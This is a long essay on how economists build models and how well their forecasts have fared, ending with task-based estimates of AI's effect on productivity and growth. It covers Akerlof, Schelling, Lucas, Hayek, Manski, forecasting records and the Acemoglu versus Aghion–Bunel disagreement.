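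Suppose cars are worth between nothing and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50 percent more to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands, but only the owner knows how good each car is. At a price of $8,000, everyone whose car is worth less than that to them offers it for sale. The average car on offer is worth $4,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $8,000. If the price drops to $6,000, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer at three quarters of that price, so no cars are sold. If owners knew as little as buyers, the average car would be worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, and cars would sell at a price in between.

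People do sell used cars, so Akerlof's result is false if taken literally. He gave no evidence that owners know more than buyers, and he stated no testable hypothesis. Sugden still thinks the model reveals something important about real markets, including those for insurance and credit.

Sugden's other case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on an eight-by-eight grid. A coin is "content" if, for example, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and discontented coins move to the nearest empty square where they would be content. Sharply separated blocks usually form, even though the rule would allow a good deal of mixing. Sugden repeated this on a computer and got the same result.

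In Sugden's account, these models are invented worlds in which we can see exactly how a cause produces an effect. They are not simplified descriptions of real places, since no amount of simplification would turn the English city of Norwich into a grid of coins. We infer from the model that the same cause may work the same way in reality, much as someone who had seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia would expect to find it in Cleveland. This inference is inductive, so the model cannot prove it correct. We can be more confident in it if the result survives changes to the model's details, and if the imagined world is credible in the way a realistic novel is, with invented events but characters who behave as real people might. Credibility also requires assumptions that "cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world", as Sugden puts it in a passage quoted in the University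 of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*.

This account describes well how economists use such models, but it sets a low standard. A plausible story can persuade people whether or not it is true, and Sugden admits that he has only a few criteria for credibility, not a full theory. Observing the effect doesn't establish the cause either. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but landlords who refused to rent to one group would produce it too. Finding out which cause operated in a particular city requires studying that city.

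### When people respond to the forecast's assumptions

Forecasts made by fitting equations to past data, with hardly any assumptions about behaviour that could be false, fail when policy changes. Robert Lucas showed why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976. The best-known example of his argument, now called the Lucas critique, is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The large statistical models of the time included this relationship, and some economists concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

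Lucas explained the same data differently. A producer who sees the price of its product rise cannot tell at first whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. It guesses that the cause is partly the former, and produces more. Output (and with it employment) therefore exceeds its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output above normal = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

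Suppose *k* is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 percent. In years when inflation varies around 2 percent, an economist will find that the percentage by which output exceeds normal equals (0.5 × inflation) − 1. By that rule, inflation of 6 percent should keep output 2 percent above normal permanently. If the government tries this, people come to expect 6 percent, and output returns to normal because 0.5 × (6 − 6) is zero. The rule described the past accurately, but it held only while people expected 2 percent.

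Policy can change *k* as well. In Lucas's model, *k* is the producers' willingness to shift production from one period to another, multiplied by the share of unexpected price variation that comes from their own market. If that share is one half, the other half comes from the general price level. If erratic policy then triples the variance of the general price level, the share falls to one quarter, and an inflation surprise of a given size has half its previous effect.

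The errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms expected it to be permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that comes and goes could have about seven times the effect in an extreme case, and 4.5 times in a more realistic one, because firms hurry to invest before it disappears.

The critique mostly doesn't apply to short-term forecasting. Lucas noted that professional forecasters forecast the next few quarters well because they kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors. But this success was not evidence that the same equations could predict the effects of a new policy.

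Lucas also proposed an answer to his critique, which is to build models from quantities that policy does not alter. The willingness to shift production, for example, depends on tastes and on technology, such as how well goods keep in storage, and Lucas expected it to be fairly stable over time and across similarly developed economies. A researcher who estimates such quantities and models expectations explicitly can forecast the effects of a new policy if the policy follows a rule that people know and understand. Lucas thought that no model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

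Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon argued that this strategy is itself open to the Lucas critique, a problem that Grossman takes up in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. The strategy treats each new rule as permanent, but if governments sometimes change their rules, sensible people will expect further changes. The deeper quantities may also move for reasons unrelated to policy. Lucas mentions in a footnote that technological change shifts the relationship between what firms use and what they produce, which is an obvious worry when forecasting AI's effects.

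### Choosing a model for its conclusion

Building models from tastes and technology gives the modeller more to choose. Suppose software doubles the amount of work a clerk can do in an hour, and the price of clerical work halves. The number of clerks then depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, purchases rise by 41 percent and the number of clerks falls by 29 percent. If it is 1.5, purchases rise by 183 percent and the number of clerks rises by 41 percent. A modeller can therefore reach either conclusion with correct algebra by choosing the elasticity that produces it.

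The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer calls this "theoretical cherry picking". *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) explains that the trouble often begins with a "bookshelf model", whose assumptions are just realistic enough that nobody dismisses it out of hand. Its author may claim little for it, but then people start to apply its conclusion to the real economy. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) compares such models to an animal that changes colour, because when critics object to the assumptions, the model's defenders can treat it as a mere theoretical exercise again. He blames the idea that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions, and the idea that all models deserve equal standing until there is a definitive test. The second idea is especially convenient for defenders of forecasting models, because that test may be decades away. Until then, we can at least compare a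 model's assumptions with what we already know.

*Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) makes a related complaint about "mathiness", which looks like mathematical theory but whose verbal claims can go further than its equations. Romer criticizes Lucas, among others, for writing that we know putting knowledge into books and machines "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". According to Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, that is true only in models where the return on such capital eventually falls to zero as more of it accumulates. If the return instead levels off high enough to make further investment worthwhile, growth can continue indefinitely. Lucas's claim about the world therefore depends on one way of setting up the model. Romer uses Akerlof's model to predict that the market for good theory may collapse if readers cannot tell it from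 mathiness.

The best reply to these charges is in Rodrik's *Economics Rules* (2015), which argues that economics needs models that contradict one another. Each model isolates one mechanism, and different mechanisms dominate in different places, so a discipline is better off with many models than with a single favourite. In the World Economic Forum's *What is dividing economists?* (2015), Rodrik compares models to maps. A cyclist and a driver need different maps, and neither is the true one. The skill lies in diagnosing which model suits the case.

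*Economics Rules by Dani Rodrik* (2016), a post on Simon Wren-Lewis's blog, gives an example from recessions. In some models, employment falls because people choose to work less, while in others it falls because firms cannot sell enough and have to cut staff. If firms are laying off workers who badly want to keep their jobs, the second kind of model is probably the better guide.

Rodrik concedes that economists are poorly trained in diagnosis and frequently choose models based on their political preferences. Rodrik (2018) contrasts keeping every model in the collection with the standard view, in which economists test models and discard those that do badly. But if a model that fails in one setting can always be used in another, it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against it. Diagnosis therefore protects against cherry-picking only if people state why they chose a model and what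 evidence would have led them to choose a different one. It also requires observable symptoms. An economist can look for layoffs during a recession, but someone choosing a model of an economy that does not exist yet has much less to observe.

### Too many facts to know

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Friedrich Hayek (1974) doubted that even a correct and well-chosen model could give reliable numbers. Inflation was accelerating, and Hayek blamed policies that most economists had recommended. He thought their underlying mistake was to imitate physics. A physicist can usually measure whatever the theory says is important. But each price in a market depends on what millions of people know, want and plan, and no observer can collect all of that. Economists therefore tend to build theories around whatever they can measure.

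The obstacle is a lack of facts. *Friedrich Hayek's The Pretence of Knowledge* quotes Hayek as granting that computers could easily insert the data into the equations and work out a prediction, if someone could find out the data. Faster computers would therefore not help much unless they also made the data easier to collect.

Hayek still considered economics scientific. In a ball game between players of similar skill, nobody can predict the score without knowing the state of every player's muscles and attention at each moment, but anyone who knows the rules can predict what kinds of play will occur. Hayek called such statements pattern predictions. For example, an economist can predict that holding rents well below the market level will cause a housing shortage, but not how many families will be looking for a flat. The prediction is scientific because it could turn out to be wrong. But it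 is less useful than a numerical forecast to an official deciding how many flats to build.

People can often predict totals without knowing the particulars. A life insurer doesn't know which customers will die next year, but it can estimate quite accurately how many will. Hayek argued that this works for large numbers of similar and largely separate events, but not where the outcome depends on how the parts fit together. Most economic outcomes are probably somewhere in between. They are less independent than deaths among insured people, because one firm's layoffs can reduce another firm's sales. Past forecasts are the best evidence of how far jobs or growth can be predicted numerically, because we can't tell from the argument from complexity alone how large the errors will be.

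### The price of a precise answer

A researcher who lacks facts can still get a precise number by assuming more. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski describes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which says that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 office clerks to learn how many have lost their jobs. Of the 800 who reply, 80 have lost their jobs. The conclusions the researcher can draw about all 1,000 clerks depend on assumptions about the 200 who didn't reply.

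| Assumption about the clerks who did not answer | Share of all 1,000 who lost their jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 28% |
| They were between one and two times as likely to lose their jobs as those who answered | 10% to 12% |
| They were exactly as likely to lose their jobs as those who answered | 10% |

All three answers use the same data. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting only the last one without good grounds for the assumption behind it. A bigger survey would not help if a fifth of the clerks still failed to reply. An ordinary confidence interval would not reveal the problem either, because it accounts only for sampling error.

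Researchers have reason to prefer a single number, since officials, journalists and funders often ask for one. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski reviews the arguments for this practice and finds that it has some appeal in limited contexts at most. The strongest objection to his alternative is that weak assumptions can leave a range too wide to use. With no assumptions, the share of clerks who will have lost their jobs by 2035 lies somewhere between 0 and 100 percent. But a researcher does not have to choose between that range and a single figure. A table like the one above lets readers stop at the strongest assumption they find believable. It also shows where they disagree, since readers who accept the weak assumptions may dispute the stronger ones. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, in which cognitive employment falls by between 0.5 and 21.5 percent, partly serve this purpose.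 But all three come from the same model, so the range leaves out any doubt about the model itself.

### What a model can do without forecasting

Some uses of a model, such as checking whether a set of claims is consistent, do not require its assumptions to be true. Suppose a forecaster expects output per worker to rise by 50 percent, average pay to rise by 20 percent, and the labour share to fall from 60 to 40 percent of national income. The labour share is average pay divided by output per worker, so the first two forecasts imply that it would fall to 60 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 48 percent. For it to reach 40 percent, pay would have to stay flat. We can therefore know, without any data about the future, that at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

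A model can also expose an unstated assumption. Someone might argue that if software doubles a clerk's output, half of all clerks will lose their jobs. In the clerk model above, this follows only if the elasticity of demand is zero, meaning that customers buy no extra clerical work at the lower price. The person making the argument may never have thought about demand, and may well reject that assumption once they see it.

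In the same model, better software increases the number of clerks if the elasticity is above one and reduces it if the elasticity is below one. A researcher who wants to know the direction of the change should therefore study how customers respond to prices before refining the estimate of how much faster clerks will work.

But we cannot learn the elasticity from the model. We also cannot learn from it whether the price of clerical work will halve (employers might keep the savings as profit), how many offices will adopt the software, or whether a recession will matter more than all of this. These questions require evidence from actual offices and customers, which is subject to the usual problems of low power and selective publication. An elasticity estimated from price changes of a few percent might also be quite wrong for a price that halves.

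## How well have economists and political scientists predicted events?

Economists and political scientists have made dated forecasts for decades, so there is a long record to compare with what happened. A raw success rate means little, because someone who predicts every morning that no new war will start that day will nearly always be right. Forecasters add something only if they beat a benchmark that takes no expertise, such as assuming that next year will look like this year, or that an event will happen about as often as it has in the past. Most expert forecasts of AI's effects, including those that Karger and colleagues collected, are for dates that have not arrived yet, so the evidence has to come from forecasts on other subjects.

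### Recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts of GDP growth with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The forecasts were the "consensus", the average of private forecasters' predictions. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, and found 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12 percent. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

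| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms | Country-years called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 88.1% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 88.0% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 92.6% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 94.8% |
| Benchmark: never forecast a recession | 0 | 0 | 88.3% |

Forecasts made the year before did very slightly worse than never predicting a recession. The rare warnings still carried some information. When the April consensus was for a recession the following year, one happened 5 times out of 13 (38 percent), well above the usual 12 percent, although 13 cases are very few.

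The count is a little unfair to forecasters, because they had to give a single growth figure and not a probability. A forecaster who sees a one in four chance that output will shrink by 3 percent and a three in four chance that it will grow by 3 percent will still forecast growth of 1.5 percent, the average of the two. But if forecasters had seen such a danger before recessions, their forecasts should at least have been lower than usual. In April of the year before a recession, forecasts averaged about 3 percent, close to the figure for all years, and were too high by nearly 6 percentage points.

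The International Monetary Fund did no better, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions and raising 14 false alarms. Forecasters also missed booms. Even in December of an unusually good year, the consensus forecast for growth was about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters miss recessions more because they lack information, or models that can produce large swings, than because they lack an incentive to predict bad news. It also suggests that the consensus may not give early warning of an AI-driven boom.

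### Inflation after the pandemic

Inflation rose around the world from 2021, and the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. For inflation one year ahead, the Bank's error was 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 and 4.60 points between spring 2021 and autumn 2023. Over the later period, the errors of the five other central banks with comparable data ranged from 3.07 points in Canada to 5.01 in Sweden. Private forecasters of British inflation had an error of 4.67 points, and their misses closely tracked the Bank's, with a correlation of 0.97.

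Bernanke judged that errors of this size were "probably inevitable", given the pandemic, supply-chain disruption and a 520 percent rise in British gas prices. The agreement among forecasters is consistent with that explanation, but it could also reflect a shared mistake. Bernanke acknowledged that any deficiencies of method were common to central banks in general. In either case, the consensus was no more reliable than a single forecast.

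The Bank did better against simple benchmarks. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compared the Bank's forecasts with a benchmark that assumes inflation will stay at its latest value, and with an autoregressive model, which predicts inflation only from its own recent values.

| Average size of error, in percentage points | Bank of England | No change | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
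| 2014–18, one year ahead | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 2014–18, three years ahead | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 |
| 2019–23, one year ahead | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 2019–23, three years ahead | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

The Bank's forecasts were usually more accurate, but their advantage was smaller in the turbulent years, and the autoregressive model was slightly better at forecasting three years ahead in those years. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Coroneo also points out that the Bank's longer forecasts stayed close to its 2 percent inflation target. Its large lead three years ahead in the calm period may therefore be due in large part to inflation staying near the target, and always forecasting 2 percent might have worked about as well.

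The newest evaluation, the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026), covers 2015 to 2025. An autoregressive model's inflation errors were about 20 percent larger than the Bank's one year ahead, but the same size two and three years ahead. The Bank's staff improved most on the statistical models when forecasting the current quarter, because they could use fresh data and judgement. The models' errors for current-quarter GDP growth were about three times as large as the staff's, largely because of the pandemic.

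Unemployment was an exception. The simple model was more accurate than the Bank for the current quarter and one year ahead, but less accurate after that. The Bank overpredicted unemployment on average at every horizon, partly because it assumed the government's furlough scheme would end on the announced date, and the government kept extending it. These forecasts looked at most three years ahead in a familiar economy. By the second year the experts had lost most of their advantage over a simple model, which is a bad sign for forecasts of growth or inflation in the 2030s.

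### Political experts and unstable countries

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports the best-known test of political forecasting. Over roughly two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a governing party gaining seats, losing seats or keeping the same number. On average, the experts did little better than if they had given each outcome a one-third chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts, and formal statistical models were more accurate still.

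Tetlock found that specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and qualified their claims did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. Tetlock still found that knowledge helped, since the experts clearly beat a group of undergraduates, but past a fairly modest level, knowing more about a region added very little accuracy.

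Statistical models seemed to offer better forecasts. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, built a model that uses only four variables to forecast instability, which includes civil war, genocide, state collapse and the overthrow of a democracy. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported that the model could distinguish countries heading for instability from stable ones two years in advance with over 80 percent accuracy. The type of regime was the strongest predictor.

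To test the model, they matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three countries in the same region that were stable at the time, much as medical researchers study a rare disease. They set the cut-off so that the percentage of outbreaks the model missed equaled the percentage of stable countries it falsely flagged. An accuracy of 80 percent therefore means that the model correctly identified about 80 percent of the outbreaks and about 80 percent of the stable cases.

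In the real world, outbreaks occur in only 1.9 percent of country-years. If the model were equally accurate there, then among 1,000 country-years it would catch 15 of the 19 outbreaks but also flag 196 country-years that stayed stable. Only about 7 percent of its warnings would be correct. Always predicting stability would be right 98 percent of the time but would miss every outbreak. The model is useful for choosing which countries to watch, since a flagged country is nearly four times as likely as average to become unstable, but its warnings are much less reliable than "80 percent accurate" suggests.

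Its accuracy didn't last, either. In *The Future Is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth, Hendrix and Moyer reran the model over different periods and found that its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Unlike the relationships in the Lucas critique, the ones in this model weakened without any single policy change causing it.

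Newer systems forecast deaths from fighting month by month in small squares on a map. Last year's map is a strong benchmark for them, because fighting tends to continue where it already is. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes a benchmark called "conflictology", which treats a square's death counts from the past 12 months as the range of likely outcomes there. A sophisticated system can do something similar. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows a forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 by VIEWS, a leading open-source early-warning system. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. The case is probably not typical, because the paper presents a competing model, which predicted 8 squares.

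### Social attitudes and individual lives

Forecasting wars and recessions may be unusually hard because both are rare. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, tested forecasts of ordinary social trends instead. Early in the pandemic, in 2020, it asked 86 teams of researchers to predict monthly changes in the United States over the next year in life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias, among other measures. A second round six months later attracted 120 teams. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as a historical average or a straight trend line, or than the combined guesses of about 800 members of the public.

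The pandemic made this an unusual year to forecast, but people would most want an expert's help in a year like that. The more accurate teams tended to use simple models, start from past data and have published on the subject they were forecasting, so expertise helped when researchers combined it with a trend line.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions about individuals. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams data from a long-running study of more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables recorded between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had lost its home. The researchers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. The best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about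 5 percent in the other outcomes. A simple regression with four predictors did almost as well as the best machine-learning models.

Sociologists know that poor children get lower grades on average, but a real difference between averages can still leave most individual outcomes unexplained. Similarly, a reliable estimate of how AI affects clerks in general would not show which clerks will lose their jobs.

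### Forecasters who beat the benchmarks

Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions, such as whether a particular leader would leave office by a given date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they took the most accurate volunteers, roughly 2 percent of the total, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams. The superforecasters stayed well ahead of the average the following year, whereas people who had merely been lucky would have slipped back towards it. They were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than ordinary volunteers were 100 days before it.

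Superforecasters start from how often similar events have happened, adjust for the details of the case, and revise frequently in small steps. This works best on precise questions that resolve within months, which made up most of the tournament questions. There is far less evidence about forecasts ten or twenty years ahead, since few of them have come due.

A July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability.

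### Predicting what a study will find

Researchers have also used prediction markets to forecast whether published findings will replicate. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a finding replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70 percent chance. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, the markets were correct for 73 percent of the findings. Giving the same answer every time would have been correct for about half.

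Traders can evidently tell strong findings from weak ones, but they are too optimistic overall. In the laboratory economics experiments that Camerer and colleagues repeated, the average market price implied that about 75 percent would replicate, but 61 percent did. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found the same bias in behavioral scientists, who overestimated how often psychology findings would replicate and how well interventions would change behavior. They were also often less accurate than simple rules.

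DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) reached a more favourable verdict in *Forecasting Social Science*, using a larger dataset. They analysed 53,298 forecasts that people had posted on a public platform about research results, and had outcomes for 66 projects. Forecasters again overestimated effects, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the specific field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

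Language models can also predict study results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans that economists had registered for their studies and asked the models to predict the results. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only papers whose results became public in 2026, after each model's reported knowledge cut-off. Nearly all the studies were randomised experiments. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, of which 862 questions from 21 papers were a fair test of the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

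Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that predicts the average effect in the other papers. Astra's advantage was proportionally smaller in root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. That error was about 0.15 for Astra, 0.19 for the benchmark and 0.20 for always predicting no effect. Part of every error is chance variation in the study itself, which no forecaster could predict. In the 19 papers where Vivalt could subtract this variation, the root mean squared error falls to 0.12 for Astra and 0.18 for the benchmark, so the model's error was about a third smaller than the benchmark's.

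The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 percent of the time, but for the oldest, GPT-5.1, they did so only 65 percent of the time. When a model gave a wider range, its error was usually larger.

These studies may have been easier to predict than most. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions, but only about a tenth matched a reported result closely enough to use. Three of Astra's 21 papers had plans that included pilot results, and those three supplied 611 of its 862 questions. Without those papers, Astra still beat the benchmark by a similar proportion. Some results might have leaked into the training data, but the models stayed ahead even when Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with the ones the models had predicted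 best.

Nobody asked people to forecast the same questions, so it is unknown whether the models are better than people, or by how much. As a substitute, Vivalt took older evaluations of development programmes and predicted the result of each from a meta-analysis of similar ones. After an adjustment for differences in effect size, Astra's mean squared error was 40 percent lower than that of the meta-analysis predictions, but with so few papers the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12). On the larger sample of papers since February, four other models beat the meta-analysis predictions by a statistically significant margin. These predictions are only a stand-in for human judgement, which can use details of a study that a meta-analysis ignores.

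### Why a society is harder to predict than a study

Suppose 60 percent of a group of jobseekers would normally find work within a year, and a training course raises this to 62 percent. A recession then lowers the figures to 50 percent without the course and 52 percent with it. A forecast that the course would add 2 percentage points is exactly right, but a forecast that 62 percent of the trainees would find work is 10 points too high.

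Shocks such as a pandemic or a jump in gas prices, which ruined the inflation forecasts, mostly cancel out in an experiment because both groups live through them. A study's plan also specifies the treatment, the participants, the outcome to be measured and the date in advance. Most effects are small, so a prediction of zero is usually close. Forecasters can also learn from thousands of earlier experiments, whereas the 153 recessions provide fewer than 153 independent cases because many countries fell into recession together in 2009.

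Skill at predicting the results of experiments may not carry over to predicting what will happen to a whole country. A trial that gives an AI tool to some clerks barely changes wages, prices or the number of clerical jobs elsewhere. If every employer adopts the tool, all of these can change, and the effect on clerks may be quite different from the one in the trial. The total effect also depends on how fast employers adopt the tool and how governments respond, neither of which is part of the trial.

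### Does missing recessions discredit the rest of economics?

Economists foresaw 5 of 153 recessions, but this is weaker evidence against their forecasts on other questions than it seems, because part of that record reflects selection. When a central bank sees trouble coming and cuts interest rates in time, the recession may never happen, so the ones that do happen are disproportionately those that nobody expected. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because forecasters who expect the central bank to succeed will forecast growth, and the data then contain no trace of the recession it prevented.

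Economists can also know how one thing affects another without knowing what will happen next. British inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. When Bank staff put the later rise in energy prices into their models, about half of the error disappeared, and other global shocks accounted for most of the rest. So the models might have come much closer with the right inputs. This evidence is weaker than an independent test, because the Bank was using its own models in hindsight to explain its own mistake. The same shocks do not explain why inflation stayed high after the peak.

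Many decisions depend on this kind of conditional knowledge. An official choosing between two training schemes needs to know which one gets more people into work, but often doesn't need a forecast of next year's unemployment rate. Economists' record of forecasting recessions is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of growth in 2035, with or without advanced AI. But it has almost no bearing on whether to trust an estimate of a training scheme's effect, which depends on how well researchers ran the study and whether others have replicated it.

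## What do economic models predict about AI, and why do they disagree?

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth faster than any large economy has recorded. Nearly all of them are conditional forecasts, and most of the economists who make them use some version of the task-based model. Much of the range comes from the numbers they put into the model. Most of the rest comes from their assumptions about how easily one kind of work can replace another and whether AI speeds up research.

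### One formula and four numbers

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the lowest of the well-known estimates, which *Sci-fi economics* praised for being definite enough to check. The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving times that part's share of total spending. If bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of spending and becomes 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 1 percent more with the same workers and machines. Economists call output for a given amount of labour and capital total factor productivity (TFP).

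Acemoglu took four inputs from existing studies. Tasks that AI could speed up account for 19.9 percent of GDP. Firms would find AI worth using on 23 percent of those. Where they use it, it saves 27 percent of labour costs, and labour makes up 57 percent of the total cost. Multiplying the four gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

so TFP would be about 0.7 percent higher after ten years than without AI. That is 0.07 percentage points a year. (Comparisons with other forecasts often go wrong here, by setting the ten-year total beside somebody else's annual rate.)

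The first two inputs imply that AI changes less than 5 percent of the economy in a decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes this low estimate to Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. In a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough, the right action depends on context, and it may be unclear even afterwards whether the diagnosis was correct. Acemoglu argues that AI can learn only to imitate average human performance on hard tasks. Korinek instead treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI becoming able to do progressively harder tasks.

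Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and got almost ten times as much.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range they thought defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of that where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
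| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |

Their change to the second input is the easiest to defend. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs US firms would profit from automating 23 percent of the vision tasks they could automate. Keeping that figure for ten years assumes AI gets no cheaper. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, one estimate of the recent trend in computing, the share rises to about half. This change alone raises Acemoglu's answer from 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

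The estimates of the cost saving are harder to choose between. Aghion and Bunel averaged three experiments, in which AI raised productivity by about 56 percent for programmers, 40 percent for analysts and 25 percent for customer service staff. Acemoglu left out the programmers because they worked on a single, narrowly defined task. His 27 percent is the average of 40 and 14, and Aghion and Bunel read the 14 percent as the gain in customer service during the first month, before staff had got used to the tool.

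Exposure makes the largest difference and has the weakest support. The 60 percent figure comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, not the tasks people do in them. It is also a share of tasks rather than of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume the two are similar. Accepting their case on costs but not on exposure gives around 2 percent over ten years, about three times Acemoglu's figure and a third of theirs.

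Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without analyzing tasks, by comparing it with past technologies. When European industry electrified, growth in output per worker rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–32. During the American computer boom, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year if it resembles electrification, or 0.8 if it resembles the computer boom, until firms have finished adopting it and growth falls back. It is hard to know which past technology AI resembles, if any. The computer boom faded after about a decade, and they suggest this was partly because a few dominant firms discouraged new ones, which they fear could happen sooner with AI.

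### When one task races ahead of the others

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. For large ones, the effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative costs change.

Imagine an economy with only two tasks, office work and repair work, which start out equally important. AI then multiplies the output of office work by 100, while repair work stays the same. Economists usually combine the tasks with this formula:

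total output = (½ × office^r + ½ × repair^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and total output is 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and total output is (5 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity | Office work rises 10% | Office work rises 100-fold | Office work becomes unlimited | Repair work's share of income after the 100-fold rise |
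|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Total rises 4.8% | Total doubles | Total doubles | 99% |
| 1 | Total rises 4.9% | Total rises 10-fold | No limit | 50% |
| 2 | Total rises 4.9% | Total rises 30-fold | No limit | 9% |

With a low elasticity, people need both tasks, so the slow one becomes a bottleneck. Its value rises until nearly all income goes to whoever does it. The same mechanism causes Baumol's cost disease, in which spending drifts towards sectors such as health care and education because their productivity grows slowly. With a high elasticity, people can live mostly on what the fast task produces, and repairers' share of income shrinks.

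Output doubles if the office staff have nothing else to do. But if AI needs no help from them and they all retrain as repairers, repair work doubles and total output nearly quadruples, which is still far less than a thirtyfold increase.

The three economies behave almost identically in the 10 percent column, where the improvement is small, so forecasters can learn very little about which one we live in from data on the early years of AI.

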